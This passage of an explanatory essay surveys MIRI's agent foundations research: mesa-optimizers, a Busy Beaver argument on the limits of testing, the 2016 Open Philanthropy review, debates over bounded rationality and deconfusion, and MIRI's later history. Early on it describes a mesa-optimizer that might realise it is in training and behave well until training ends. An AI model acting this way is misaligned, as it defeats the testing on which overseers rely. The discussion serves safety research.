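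Parts that nobody designed are harder to guard against. Machine-learning researchers find it easier to search for a program that translates well than to write one. If the problem is rich enough and the search is powerful enough, the program that the search finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. *Embedded Agency* calls the original search the base optimizer and such a program a mesa-optimizer. The standard example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

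A mesa-optimizer must do well by the base optimizer's standard during training, or the search would have rejected it. But it can't repeat the entire search, so it probably pursues an easier goal that usually coincides with success by that standard. A capable one might also understand that it is in training and behave well until training ends.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why testing can't rule this out. Suppose a program should print only 1s, printing a 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the program's code. Some programs of length n print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. Let B(n) be the largest number of 1s that any of these programs prints before its first 0. To be certain that a program of length n is safe, a tester would have to watch it print more than B(n) 1s. B(n) is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function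 a program can compute.

The average wait is no better. There are at most 2<sup>n</sup> programs of length n, so even if all the others are harmless, the average is at least

$$\frac{B(n)}{2^n}.$$

Since 2<sup>n</sup> is computable, this average still grows faster than any computable function. The argument applies to testers who see only the output. Someone who could read the code might be able to predict the 0, which is one reason Demski and Garrabrant list transparency among the topics of subsystem alignment.

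### The review of 2016

MIRI's researchers thought these problems were central to making advanced AI safe, but many others did not. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, carried out the most thorough outside assessment. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best recent work, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflective reasoning. Eight outside academics and several technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in the review. One staff member at Open Philanthropy also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

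The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that solving them was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

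Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said its judgement of the agenda's relevance was particularly tentative. Among its advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic.

The review is weaker evidence about logical induction than about the rest of the programme, because that result was unpublished at the time and only Christiano and one member of staff reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. A year later, Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

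MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the work's value, but outsiders also had no quick way to recognise success. Soares hoped that MIRI's judgement about which problems to pursue would become easier to assess as it built a record of solving them or failing to.

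Several reviewers objected to the kind of result MIRI wanted. One wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now, not what it would do after unlimited thinking. This reviewer preferred work like the correction researchers had found for Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that overestimates how good situations are. The correction improved the performance of real systems. Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on rough heuristics instead of proofs.

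Soares replied that existing researchers could handle problems like the one with Q-learning without MIRI's help. He argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. He traced most of the disagreement to how hard it is to align an AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and to whether basic research can change which kind of powerful AI people build first.

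On the second question, events so far support the reviewers. In 2018, MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, but companies still build their most capable systems with gradient descent. The first question is still open.

### Starting from limited resources

Other critics accepted that AI needs a theory of reasoning but thought MIRI was wrong to start with unlimited computing power. In an online discussion of unbounded solutions, one of them argued that paradoxes often arise because a theorist takes a quantity to infinity too early. He wanted a theory that assumes finite computing power from the start, as probability theory assumes finite information, and considers larger and larger amounts only as the last step. Such theories already explain features of human thinking that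 would only count as irrational under unbounded models.

The researcher defending unbounded solutions replied that an acceptable one should be the limit of algorithms that an ordinary computer could run. Exact Solomonoff induction qualifies because it is limit computable. Ignoring computing requirements also helps to isolate a problem. For example, nobody knew how an AI should infer its operator's values from the operator's behaviour, even with a perfect method of induction, so adding a constraint on computing power would only have complicated the problem.

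The same researcher was also working on a bounded model, in which an agent usually takes good actions but sometimes slips. It takes action a with a probability proportional to

$$p(a)\,e^{\alpha\,E[U\mid a]},$$

where p(a) is its initial tendency to take the action, E[U | a] is the expected value, and α measures how rational the agent is. With two equally natural actions worth 1 and 0, an agent with α = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 5 picks it 99% of the time.

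An agent of this kind has a reason to hand over to a successor with a higher α, unless the handover has too many drawbacks. It also has a reason not to put off pressing a button forever, because its successor might fail to press it. The calculation still required the agent to do all of its successor's thinking, so the method did not yet achieve Vingean reflection. The researcher hoped to find shortcuts that needed less computation. For example, someone who can't solve a logic puzzle, but knows that a coin toss decided whether it has a solution, can sensibly assign a 50% chance to there being one.

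This exchange suggests the two approaches are less opposed than they sound. Logical induction combines them, since it replaces an uncomputable ideal with a computable reasoner, but the results proved about it describe only its behaviour in the limit.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

In September 2018, Richard Ngo coined the name by which the disagreement became known, "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* recounts that he described a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact definition and obeys simple laws everywhere. An animal's fitness depends on many details of its body and surroundings, so a general theory of fitness predicts little about a particular animal. If intelligence is like fitness, a perfect theory of ideal agents might reveal little about the systems engineers build. Ngo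 linked his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about this mindset.

He later restated the core issue as how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He has since come to hold a view very close to the one he had criticised.

Some of the people he was describing, and some of his fellow sceptics, denied that this was their real disagreement. Someone can believe that an exact theory of rationality exists and still think it useless for safety. To support MIRI's programme, one has to believe that researchers can learn more about ideal agents than they already know, that this knowledge would help engineers build AI systems they understand better, and that it would come in time to affect real systems. Logical induction and reflective oracles are good evidence for the first claim but offer little support for the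 other two.

### The aim of removing confusion

MIRI's defenders reply that critics have misunderstood what the research is for. Soares calls the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in similar ways. Later mathematicians found better concepts, which students can now learn without repeating the work.

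Soares thinks our ideas about AI are still in the earlier state. Deep Blue reasoned only about a chessboard, so nobody needed to worry that it would take over the world, however fast its computer was. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, while a chess program with a perfect model of its board is not.

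Before the 2016 review, Yudkowsky had said he expected techniques that people could use in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a subject it didn't understand.

*Embedded Agency* compares agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. It expresses less concern about particular failures, such as the one in the five-and-ten problem, than about developers building powerful systems while relying on concepts of agency that don't apply to agents inside the world.

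The aim of reducing confusion answers the objection that real systems don't search for proofs, but it also makes the programme hard to evaluate, because a theorist can feel less confused without being right. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that outsiders would have to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations. The theorems provide a partial check, since logical induction made precise several requirements that earlier writers could only describe. There is no similar check yet for the claim that clearer concepts will lead to safer machines.

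### After MIRI's programme

In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that involved writing software to test ideas about alignment, and it kept most of the details private. It began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024). In 2023 it started to move towards communications and governance, aiming to inform policymakers and the public about what it considered a dire situation and to argue for shutting down frontier AI development.

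The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) described this as parting ways, with the team's members continuing as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding.

A reader of the MIRI (2024) newsletter that announced the change found it odd. The reader argued that the purpose of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time for something, so an organisation that wants a pause should also want to support research on the problems it thinks people must solve. In a discussion of the MIRI (2025) fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

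Research on these questions has continued after the team ended, though no single institution now leads it. In 2025, Demski published his results on trust between an agent's selves, with Hsia and Rapoport. ARC continues to study how to estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments, and in 2026 it applied the idea to neural networks with random weights. Lewandowski and colleagues began studying agents smaller than their world through their work in reinforcement learning. *Embedded Agency* used Hutter's AIXI as its main contrast, and Hutter now works on embedded agency too. In 2025, he and Wyeth published a paper on how his theory fails for embedded agents.
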